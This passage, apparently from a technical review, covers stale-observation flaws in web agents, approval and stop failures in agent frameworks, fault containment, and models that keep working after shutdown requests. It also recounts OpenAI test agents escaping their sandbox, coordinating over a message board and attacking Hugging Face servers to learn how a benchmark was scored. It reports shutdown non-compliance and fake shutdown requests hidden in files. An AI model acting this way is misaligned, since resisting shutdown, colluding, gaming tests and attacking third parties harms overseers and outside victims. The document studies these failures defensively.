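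The guarantee also assumes that someone has listed every route by which the agent's authority could lead to an action. The checker safely returns "unknown" if a listed service can't answer, but it doesn't look for a report from an unlisted service, so it may declare that the agent has stopped when it hasn't. For example, an agent that can run code might schedule a job on a machine that its owner has forgotten about. Keeping the list complete is another case of complete mediation, here across several companies, and is probably the hardest part of the design to achieve.

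Such a list would be easier to keep if agents could reach outside services only through a gateway that records each one. The services would still have to cooperate. If a service offers no barrier, no enforced deadline and no reliable way to check what happened to a request, a verdict of "stopped" is never justified for actions through it. The owner should withhold permission for those actions until just before the commit point.

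## Web and tool-using agents that act on what they saw earlier

An agent with up-to-date permission can still do the wrong thing if the facts behind its decision have changed. Suppose someone tells an agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but while it is deciding, the price rises to $700. The agent is still allowed to use the card and the account, but it buys the ticket based on the old price.

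### The seconds between looking and acting

Agents that operate websites and other software work in a loop. The agent observes the page by taking a screenshot or reading its underlying structure. A language model then decides what to do next, and the surrounding software carries out the action, such as a click. In TOCTOU terms, the observation is the check and the action is the use, so each round has a window, about as long as the model's reasoning, in which the page can change.

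*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between seeing the screen and acting on it for the model Claude Opus 4.6. Across ten desktop tasks, the gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Jiang and colleagues put a typical reasoning step for a browser agent at 5 to 15 seconds. Many agents decide from a single snapshot, whereas a person who hesitates that long usually keeps watching the screen and can hold back a click when something moves.

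Web pages keep changing in the meantime, and browsers give an outside program no way to hold a page still. On the Forbes homepage, Jiang and colleagues found an advertisement that loaded late and partly covered the spot an agent was about to click, so the click could open the advertiser's page instead. Nobody had set a trap. They define the flaw as follows. Let s₁ be the state of the page when the agent looks, s₂ its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) the button or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The agent has a TOCTOU problem if

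s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

By this definition, a page can change a great deal without causing trouble, as long as the action still refers to the same thing.

### TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong built the first benchmark for this flaw in tool-using agents, TOCTOU-Bench, in August 2025. They started from AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and kept the 66 ordinary tasks that need at least two tool calls. They checked each task by hand and found 56 in which a later call depends on data from an earlier call being unchanged. These are possible flaws, because nothing goes wrong unless the data changes between the calls, and they did not estimate how often that happens.

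Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences on an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One rewrites the user's request to discourage plans in which the agent checks something and acts on it later. This reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53, probably because most requests were so explicit that they left the agent little choice of tools.

Another defence is a monitor that halts the agent when it is about to complete a risky pair of calls. GPT-4o was used to identify the risky pairs in advance from the tool descriptions alone. The monitor caught 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 percent of those in the agent's plans. Whether an old value matters often depends on what the user wanted from the tool, which the descriptions don't show.

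The remaining defence fuses two calls into one, so the model no longer reasons between them. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. This old remedy of combining check and use in one operation was by far the most effective of the three defences. But it only works for pairs of calls where ordinary software can decide what to do with the first result. An agent that has to read an email before deciding whether to pay the attached invoice can't fuse the two steps.

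With all three defences in place, the share of completed runs that contained a flaw fell from 12 percent to 8 percent. Out of 66 tasks, that is roughly eight runs falling to five, which could easily be chance. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why only 12 percent of completed runs contained a flaw when 55 of the 66 plans did. If the count came from the monitor, it would have missed most of the flaws.

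### Later tests with newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, and few studies have examined this flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review of the field, listed only two, TOCTOU-Bench and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, have since tested newer models on ordinary changes with no attacker involved. In each task, the agent reads a value, the software changes that value without announcing it, and the agent later acts. The original page stays available throughout, so the agent can always look again. In one set of tasks, an agent books a clinic appointment after the location of the session has moved. In the other, it approves an insurance claim after the policy's limit has changed. The correct amount is

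the smaller of (claim − deductible) and the current limit

Suppose the claim is $900, the deductible is $100, and the limit falls from $1,000 to $500 after the agent reads it. The agent should approve $500, but if it relies on the old limit, it will approve $800.

Kadu and colleagues varied what the final confirmation page showed:

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link to the source | Current value |
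|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 correct | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 looked up the insurance policy again in all ten runs where the page showed nothing extra, but it failed every clinic task under the same condition. The wording may explain the difference, because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions included no similar hint. When the clinic page included a reminder to verify the location and a link, the agent followed the link in only one of 16 runs.

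The samples are small, and the models received their screenshots in different ways, so the table can't be used to rank them. The improvement for Sonnet 5 is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study, but the clinic result still is. It suggests that even a strong model can't be relied on to look again unprompted, and that a general reminder may do little. Displaying the current value beside the confirm button takes little work, and the software can do it whether or not the agent is cautious.

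### Ten browser agents

Jiang and colleagues ran ten popular open-source agents through a benchmark called DynWeb. It contains nine specially built pages that change on a fixed schedule, and tasks on five real sites: eBay, Amazon, Yahoo Finance, CoinMarketCap and Google Sheets. The changes are of three kinds:

| Kind of change | Cases | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 3 built, 2 real | A subscription pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
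| Data | 4 built, 3 real | The ticket price passes the user's limit | 10 of 10 |
| Expiry | 2 built | A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, got through every layout case and failed all the rest.

The seven agents click at a position on the screen, so if a banner pushes the button down, the click lands on whatever has taken its place. The other three refer to the button's element in the page's structure, so the click follows the button if it moves and usually fails if it disappears, which is safer than hitting something else. The reference works like the file handle that fixes the Unix file race. Reading the page's structure doesn't protect an agent that still clicks by position, as Midscene does, and it failed every layout case.

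Binding an action to a page element does not protect against a changed price, because the purchase button is the same element at $500 and at $700. The agent based its decision on the price shown elsewhere on the page, which the reference to the button does not include. To be safe, the action would have to include the condition it depends on, in this case that the price is at most $600. Similarly, a reference to an input box does not indicate whether the code the agent is about to type has expired.

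These results show that agents can act on outdated information, but not how often this happens in everyday use, because the pages built for the tests were timed to change while the agent was reasoning. Some of the real cases also use a strict standard. In two of them, the agent must give the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin and fails if the price has moved by the time it answers, which would often happen to a person reading the price out over the phone too.

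*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of faults in software for such agents, traces 26.3 percent of failures to observations that were nonexistent, stale or not tied to the live target. This is only a rough guide to how often stale observations cause failures, since they are one part of that category and their share must be lower.

Jiang and colleagues assume an outside attacker who controls the website, although most of the changes they use also happen by accident on legitimate sites. They report no case of anyone using this timing gap against a real user.

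### Checking just before the action

Jiang and colleagues propose recording changes to the page while the model reasons. Their monitor uses two standard browser features. One reports text, links and buttons that appear, vanish or change, and the other reports elements that change size. The monitor ignores purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour. Immediately before the agent acts, the monitor checks the record. If it contains any changes, the monitor cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action goes ahead.

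They added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI, ran each of the 14 cases ten times, and counted a case as failed if any run went wrong. Without the check, the agent failed all 14 cases, and a warning in its instructions to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. With the check, it failed none. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each round.

A small gap remains because the browser treats the check and the click as separate commands, and the page can change between them. Jiang and colleagues measured this gap at about 0.13 seconds, roughly a 77th of a ten-second reasoning step. It is also hard to hit on purpose, because the length of the reasoning varies. If the reasoning time is equally likely to fall anywhere within a range of D seconds, and the gap lasts w seconds, a single page change hits the gap with a probability of at most

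w / D

A gap of 0.13 seconds is 2.6 percent of a 5-second range. In stress tests with pages that tried to hit the gap, Jiang and colleagues recorded only two or three successes per 1,000 trials. That rate seems acceptable for ordinary browsing but less so for large payments, since a hostile site that many agents visit would still succeed against a few of them.

The failure rate of zero also doesn't mean the agent finished its tasks, because a cancelled action counts as a success for the check. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the agent completed. If a login code expires before the model can finish reasoning, the check only replaces a failed login with an alert.

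The monitor can detect only changes that reach the page. In Kadu and colleagues' clinic tasks, the location changed in the clinic's records after the agent moved on to the booking form, so a monitor on that form would probably have detected nothing. Checks that compare screenshots miss even more. Xu found that such a comparison missed nearly all changes that left no visible trace.

To close the gap completely, the check has to happen where the action takes effect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds. Current browsers can't do this, but a shop or an airline could do it on its own server by accepting an order marked "at most $600" and rejecting it if the price is higher. Stock exchanges have long done this with limit orders.

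### An approval that outlived what was approved

A person's approval can go out of date in the same way. In July 2025 the security company Check Point reported a flaw, later numbered CVE-2025-54136, in the AI code editor Cursor. Cursor can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking AI programs to other software. A settings file in each project gives every connection a name and a command to run, and Cursor asked the user to approve each new connection once. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that Cursor tied this approval to the name alone, so if the command under that name later changed, Cursor ran the new command without asking again.

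An approval step can also fail by pausing one action while others go ahead. Cursor's prompt did hold the command until the user answered, but the approval never expired. The user had approved a name, and other people could change what it referred to, even months later. The Unix file race involved the same mistake.

Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July, 13 days after the report. Any change to a connection's settings, even an added space, now triggers the approval prompt again. The official record, MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10. An outside attacker would have needed permission to edit a shared project, or access to files on the user's computer. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to the record on 4 August, listing no exploitation.

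The fix covers the settings on the user's side, but an MCP server, the program that provides the tools, can change while those settings stay the same. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of these servers, found that 40.6 percent of those with more than one published version had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier. Few programs seem to catch such changes. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined whether programs ask the user again when an approved tool starts to accept a wider range of inputs, such as any folder instead of just one. None of the six programs whose behaviour could be determined did so. The documentation for two others, including Cursor, did not settle the question.

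For payments, *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes tying each approval to a specific recipient and amount. The software records the details the person approved and compares them with those in the request as it leaves the browser. If they differ, it stops the payment and asks again. This check still works if the person takes twenty minutes to reply, but it doesn't detect whether the reason for the payment has disappeared in the meantime. If the company called off a conference during those twenty minutes, the deposit would still match what the person approved.

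### Which changes should stop an agent

Every one of these checks can also stop an action for no good reason. If a page changes every p seconds and the model reasons for T seconds, a check that reacts to every change stops a share of the agent's actions equal to

the smaller of 1 and T / p

If the agent reasons for ten seconds and an advertisement on the page refreshes every 30 seconds, the check stops a third of all actions. A row of pictures that rotates every five seconds makes it stop every action, so the agent gets nothing done. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the check raises needless alerts and suggest that websites keep advertisements away from their main controls. Site owners who depend on advertising revenue have little reason to do this.

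Frequent approval requests cause a similar problem, because people who get many requests tend to stop reading them. In the tool updates that *SchemaCaps* studied, asking again after any change to a tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests, 807 of them for changes to a description or title only. Asking only when a tool accepts inputs it did not accept before would have cut the number to 693, but would have missed 22 changes that the paper's more careful method flags. Ignoring descriptions also carries some risk, because the language model reads them to decide how to use a tool.

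Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured what over-sensitive checks cost. They took 16 operations that an agent might perform on a company's computer systems, such as deleting an unused file or granting someone a role, and made a change between the agent's reading of a record and its action. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit log, made no difference to it. They compared three checks, each of which the database carries out in the same step as the action:

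| The check stops the action if | Harmless changes blocked | Actions completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record in question has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A condition written for this action no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

Without a check, 45.5 percent of all actions were unsafe. All three checks prevented every unsafe action that the written conditions covered. The percentages depend on the mix of changes that Zheng and colleagues chose, so the order of the three checks is more informative than the 80 percent figure. The most precise check took about 0.2 milliseconds.

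The weakness of this check is that someone has to think of the conditions in advance. Zheng and colleagues also tried five dangers that their conditions did not mention, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. All five got past the check every time. The two cruder checks caught three and missed the two in which the relevant change was stored somewhere else. It therefore seems sensible to use written conditions for routine actions and to add a cruder check for rare, irreversible ones, where a needless stop does little harm. For the plane ticket, the conditions would cover the price, the flight and the availability of a seat, and changes to the advertisements would not matter.

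The software should also keep its own log of what the agent saw. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the language model to report which version of a record it had read, some models gave the wrong number. Sometimes that number happened to match the changed record, and 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe action. No decisions led to an unsafe action when the software stored the version number itself.

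Letting a model look and reason again after a check stops its action can make things worse on a page that keeps moving. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026), a model had to click a slowly drifting balloon. At two pixels a second, its original click hit the balloon in all 100 trials. When the software restarted the model's reasoning after each detected movement, the agent missed in all 100, because the balloon drifted out of reach during the extra seconds. When the software kept the decision and updated only the click's position, the agent hit the balloon every time, even at twice the speed, and the update took about a thousandth of a second. Restarting worked well only when the target jumped once and then stayed still.

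Updating old information is not always enough to make an action safe. In another of Chen and Wang's tasks, a trading signal reversed while the model was reasoning. This changed the right action, so the model had to decide again. Software can safely refresh the position of a button without consulting anyone, but if it refreshes the price in a purchase, it also has to check the new price against the user's limit and ask again if the price exceeds it.

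The explanation an agent receives when an action is blocked affects whether it retries. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small models retried them. When the notice stated only that the version had changed, and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2 percent of the time. When it named the condition that had failed and gave the current value, they retried 1.6 percent of the time. The check stayed in force in both cases, so the vague notice caused many more futile attempts but did not make the action more likely to go through.

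## Approval, stop and timeout controls in agent frameworks

A check works only if the software around the agent holds the action back until the check has finished. Most developers get this software from an agent framework, a ready-made package that passes the model's requests to tools and includes functions for pausing until a person approves, cancelling a run and setting a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these functions in six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none does everything the function names suggest.

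### Four promises

Khan starts from four things that a user would reasonably assume:

1. While the agent waits for approval, none of the actions the user wants to control take place.
2. An action that someone rejects never takes place.
3. When a paused task resumes, no action takes place twice.
4. Once the user has seen a stop or a timeout, no further action takes place.

The guarantees of approval, stop and timeout controls apply at the commit point, when an action takes effect. A program may keep calculating after a stop, as long as it doesn't send an email or take a payment.

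No framework makes these promises formally. LangGraph's makers describe its approval function as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which most readers would take to mean the whole task pauses. Khan calls the failures a mismatch between what users expect and what they get, and leaves it to the frameworks' developers to decide which are bugs.

The main tests used no language model. Each ran a tiny workflow with one control and a tool that wrote a line to a log at its commit point. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. This method can prove that a failure exists and show its cause, but it can't measure how often the failure happens in real use.

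### The action beside the approval

Suppose an agent decides to refund a customer and email them a confirmation, and the refund needs a manager's approval. If the framework starts both actions in the same step, the email goes out while the refund waits for the manager. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already been sent a message confirming it.

Khan reproduced this failure in five of the six frameworks. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's input only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause that could fail this way. The five affected frameworks schedule their work in four different ways and run in two programming languages, so a single programming mistake can't explain the failure.

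A faster answer from the manager would not prevent the second action, because in every failing test that action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver the answer. Khan also varied the length of the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, and the action still ran in all 20 trials at each length.

Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to check that the small ones were not a special case. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause. The 331 parallel actions due in a later step did not, nor did the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch. The action a manager is asked to approve therefore does wait, and the danger comes from other actions in the same step as the approval.

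Khan compares the failure to a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, with the pause as the window between check and use. It is perhaps better described as a lapse in complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked, because the email never goes through the approval check.

Khan argues that any framework that runs actions in parallel and pauses only one branch has three options. It can make every other consequential action wait its turn, which loses some of the speed of running in parallel, let those actions through, or send each one to a separate component that knows about the pause and decides whether to release it. None of the tested frameworks makes the other actions wait or sends them to such a component.

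### Repeated and late actions

The other failures vary more between frameworks:

| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval | Action repeats after resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
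| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval beforehand | Not tested | Yes | Lands first, then the timeout appears |

Actions repeat because both versions of LangGraph restart a paused step from its beginning. If a step charges a card and then pauses for approval, resuming it charges the card again. LangGraph's documentation warns about this. The three frameworks without the problem record completed work and skip it when they resume.

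Whether cancellation stops a tool depends on how the developer wrote it. Python can interrupt a tool that regularly hands back control, and such tools stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. But a tool on a separate thread keeps running after the framework has reported the cancellation, and in JavaScript, so does a tool that regularly hands back control. Users can't tell from the stop button whether a tool will stop.

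The OpenAI framework doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which is inconvenient but avoids offering a limit it can't enforce. CrewAI reports a timeout only after the action finishes, so the user waits past the deadline. Microsoft's framework and the Python version of LangGraph had no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan used Python's usual timeout method for both.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) found a similar failure in Crewroom, a desktop agent program that Joshi built. When a user interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command still ran to the end and took effect in all three runs. The false report may do as much harm as the late action, because a person or model relying on it may run the command again.

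Joshi recommends that a stop should also withdraw any approval request still on the screen. Otherwise someone may click "Allow" a minute later and start an action in a task they thought was over. After a crash, the program should tell the model that the outcome of an interrupted action is unknown and that it should check before repeating it. Joshi's own product, Crewroom, met only 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist, failed 14 and was not tested on the other five. Nobody else rated it, but Joshi had little reason to exaggerate its failures.

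A company could move its agents to a platform such as Temporal, which records each completed action so that a restarted workflow doesn't repeat it. Temporal prevented repeats in Khan's tests, but parallel actions still went ahead during a pause, and some actions still took effect after a cancellation or a timeout. Temporal's makers do not promise to prevent these problems.

### How often models trigger the failure

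A parallel action can run without waiting for an approval only if the agent's plan puts both in the same step. Khan gave models ten tasks, each with one consequential action and two harmless lookups, and counted how often a model requested the action and a lookup together. In a second test, models planned three of the tasks that had produced this pattern, and LangGraph ran the plans with a simulated action.

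| Model | Risky plans, ten tasks | Actions that ran during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (a different version in each test) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

In total, 215 of 1,200 live runs leaked. Every risky plan led to a leak, so

share of runs that leak = share of runs with a risky plan × 1

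That factor of 1 was almost inevitable because Khan's test workflow put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If a developer had put the approval directly before the consequential action, only the harmless lookup would have run during the pause. The live test confirms how the framework behaves, but 18 percent is not an estimate of how often real agents do harm this way.

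The risky plan was much rarer on ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, an existing benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. In 431 turns that used tools, the models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 turns with a consequential action also included a lookup.

Two consequential actions in one turn are more worrying, because approving or rejecting one has no effect on the other. Claude never requested two in one turn on τ-bench, but GPT-4o did in 9 of its 52 turns with a consequential action. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as releasing new software and notifying the team, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. τ-bench's own solutions require at least two changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks, so jobs that need several changes are fairly common.

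The failure therefore seems rare in everyday customer service and likely in work that splits into separate actions. These rates come from models that are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may plan differently. The framework's behaviour doesn't depend on the model, so a company that switches to a model that more often acts in parallel could start to see leaks without changing its own code.

### Thirteen public incidents

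Khan also searched the public pages where users report problems with the six frameworks, and found 13 incidents that clearly involved a failed stop or approval function. Six involved work that was repeated after a pause, five involved several approvals pending at once, and two involved work that continued after a cancellation. Users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex reported all 13.

None of the reports in the collection describes the most serious failure, in which a parallel action takes effect while the user is deciding whether to approve. The five reports about multiple approvals involve the same missing safeguard, but they describe answers going to the wrong place or steps running again. Users might not notice a parallel action taking effect early, or might blame the tool for it. This failure may also have seldom happened. LangGraph has the largest public record of problems, so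 the collection can't show which framework fails most.

The incidents were accidents, but an outside attacker could also cause the failure. Khan tested this with malicious text in a customer's support ticket. GPT-4o produced the risky plan in 95 of 100 runs, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. There is no report of an agent exploiting the gap for its own ends. It is an open question whether models would bundle their actions differently once they noticed that some need approval, since Khan's main tests gave them no approvals to notice.

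### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that every consequential action must ask for permission before its commit point. Each action carries the name of its run and a key that stays the same if the framework repeats it. The gate works through these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released an action with this key in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
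3. If someone has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework may still start actions in the wrong order or restart a step, but no action can take effect until the gate releases it. If a tool keeps running after its run is cancelled, the gate refuses its action. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and every failure Khan had reproduced in the six frameworks was blocked.

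The gate pauses only the actions marked as needing approval. In the refund example, the email would still go out unless the developer had marked it too, in which case the manager would have to decide on both the refund and the email. This lets harmless work continue, but someone has to work out in advance which actions belong together.

The gate adds little delay. On 20 customer-service tasks, it took a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write (an action that changes something) and never more than 3.3. The tasks took about 37 seconds. The gate released all 20 legitimate writes. Saving each decision to disk so that it can survive a crash raises the typical delay to about 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still trivial compared with the time a person takes to decide.

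The gate is effective only if every tool that can change something goes through it, a requirement called complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one, that tool works as before and nobody gets a warning. Khan therefore also tested Linux settings that let a tool's program contact only the gate over the network. A forgotten tool then fails the first time it tries to reach an outside service, so the mistake causes an error instead of letting the tool bypass the gate unnoticed. Tools that change shared files need further restrictions. Connecting the gate takes about 20 lines of code, but finding every tool in a large system that can change something is much more work.

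If a repeated action has a new key, the gate treats it as a new action, as payment services do with their identifiers. If two different payments share a key, the gate refuses the second. The second mistake is safer because somebody will probably notice the refusal.

Tools must refuse to act when the approval gate is unreachable. An unanswered request holds its action indefinitely unless a simple timer rejects it after a set period. The gate doesn't check whether the facts behind an approval have changed, and it can't recall an action it has already released.

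Even this short set of rules was hard to get right. Random testing exposed an early error that let the gate release the same action twice, and a mathematical check of the design found another error that ordinary tests had missed. Khan designed the gate and ran the evaluation, so independent tests in real companies would be valuable.

### Stopping a fault that has spread

The gate can block a cancelled run, but somebody has to know which run to cancel. When several agents work together, one agent's mistake may already have influenced the others by the time an alert arrives. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a smart-home service where one agent supplies a schedule, an assistant answers questions and switches a lamp, and a third agent controls other devices without using the schedule.

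The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule and raised an alert 15 seconds after the assistant started work. By then, the error had affected 15 of 81 tasks, and the assistant had sent 7 wrong lamp commands. Another 13 wrong commands could still be prevented, and the first was due 7.6 seconds after the alert. These figures are medians over several runs.

In the team's other test workflows, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert came, so cancelling waiting actions would have prevented almost none of them. The rest would come from work that had not yet started. A controller therefore has to find every agent that has read the bad information and block what those agents might do next.

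Airlock records what each agent reads and writes. After an alert, it follows the record forward from the faulty output. It can then pause every affected agent, which Zhan and colleagues call full quarantine, or make a selective cut, which blocks only the actions the operator wants to protect. In the smart home, the selective cut withdraws the assistant's permission to switch the lamp but lets it keep answering questions.

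The command to stop takes time to arrive. At the busiest of the three sites, one control message in a hundred took about 2.3 seconds or longer. That is soon enough for a lamp command due in 7.6 seconds, but too late for one due in two. When Airlock plans a selective cut, it therefore counts on blocking an action only if

current time + safety margin + expected message delay < earliest time the action could take effect

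The margin is 50 milliseconds, and the expected delay is normally 400 milliseconds. When the researchers slowed control messages by four seconds, a version of Airlock that ignored deadlines let a faulty action through in one of 12 runs, while the full version let none through.

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the stop functions of LangGraph and A2A, a standard for passing tasks between agents. The last column gives the median share of healthy work that survived without rework.

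| Control | Runs with no faulty action after the alert | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, go back to an earlier point | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, selective cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Rolling LangGraph back to an earlier point also repeated 25 outside actions. The difference between Airlock's two modes, quarantine and the selective cut, could be due to chance in these runs. The difference was clear when the fault spread heavily, with quarantine keeping 54 percent of healthy work and the selective cut keeping all of it.

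The researchers also tested six sets of language models with real lamps, calendars and room announcements. Airlock prevented every wrong command and announcement after the alert. When the error started in the main plan, the selective cut let the assistant answer five of six questions correctly, while quarantine left all six unanswered.

How early an alert arrives can matter more than how sophisticated the response is. After the late alert in the original smart-home test, the selective cut stopped the lamp commands and kept the assistant running, but the assistant gave about 33 answers based on the bad schedule and no correct ones. Quarantine gave no answers, which would usually be better than wrong ones. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the faulty output kept all 45 answers correct, whereas either mode of Airlock averaged only 9.

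Most of the tests also gave Airlock a correct alert that named the source of the fault. In practice, finding the source may take far longer than sending the stop. Zhan and colleagues assume that agents do not adapt to evade Airlock, and that all messages and actions pass through it. Their tests therefore measure how well Airlock contains errors and agents that misbehave in fixed ways, but not how well it would contain an adaptive agent.

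Airlock is also limited by scale. With 63 agents at 63 simulated sites, the records reached the controller 52 to 91 seconds late, and 21 of 22 runs had at least one faulty action after the alert. But Airlock reported those cases as undecided and never declared the fault contained, so an operator would know to keep looking, as with Zhu and Wang's verdict of "unknown".

### When the model declines to stop

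In all these failures, the framework's controls let an action through regardless of the model's goals. A model can also keep working after it receives a request to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of software work and asking seven models to continue. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

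Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply roughly 1,200 times. The failure rate was 0.8 percent on one coding benchmark, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' sessions. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the second benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 percent on all three.

Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine, which accounted for 61 percent of the failures in the developers' sessions. Models often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Others doubted the request, and on the first benchmark about half gave no reason. In 18.5 percent of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the reply for postponing, so not every failure was resistance.

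Without the signature check, models were worse at telling real requests from fake ones. Qwen's rate on the second benchmark rose to 47.5 percent, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23 percent. An outsider can easily disrupt a model that stops whenever any text tells it to. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Qwen obeyed none.

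The tests cover only software work and six ways of wording the request. They don't measure whether an agent would try to prevent its operator from sending the request. Biyani and colleagues also point out that a model's agreement to stop does not show that its program has ended. A cooperative model could agree at once while a tool it had started kept running, as the command in Crewroom did.

The two problems need different remedies. Better training might make a model more likely to stop when told, but it would not recall an email that the framework had already sent. A gate that blocks every action from a cancelled run works whether or not the model complies, provided the model has no other way to reach external systems. The EU's AI Act requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems, and a button that only sends the model a request to stop would be a weak way to meet that duty.

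## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026: warnings acted on late

A stop function has no effect until somebody decides to use it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI only began stopping the tests eight days after the break-in, although some of its staff had seen signs of trouble in late May. OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives the date, and often the minute, of the main events, so readers can work out where most of the delay occurred.

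### The scale of the incident

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the tests in an environment designed to keep the agents off the internet and intended each agent to work alone. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

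The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another on an internal service they all used, and some of the agents got out onto the internet.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, sent researchers to OpenAI to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

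Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July (all times are UTC), according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages one action every 22 seconds. On the busiest day, 11 July, the agents took 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The true pace was probably higher, since some records are missing, but it was still far below the 100 actions a second in Parakhin's simulation. At that pace, a lag of a few seconds in a control would have made little difference.

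In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected a scorer to check how they got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

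### From the first sighting to the public statement

This timeline combines OpenAI's report with the accounts of Hugging Face and of Wijk and colleagues:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
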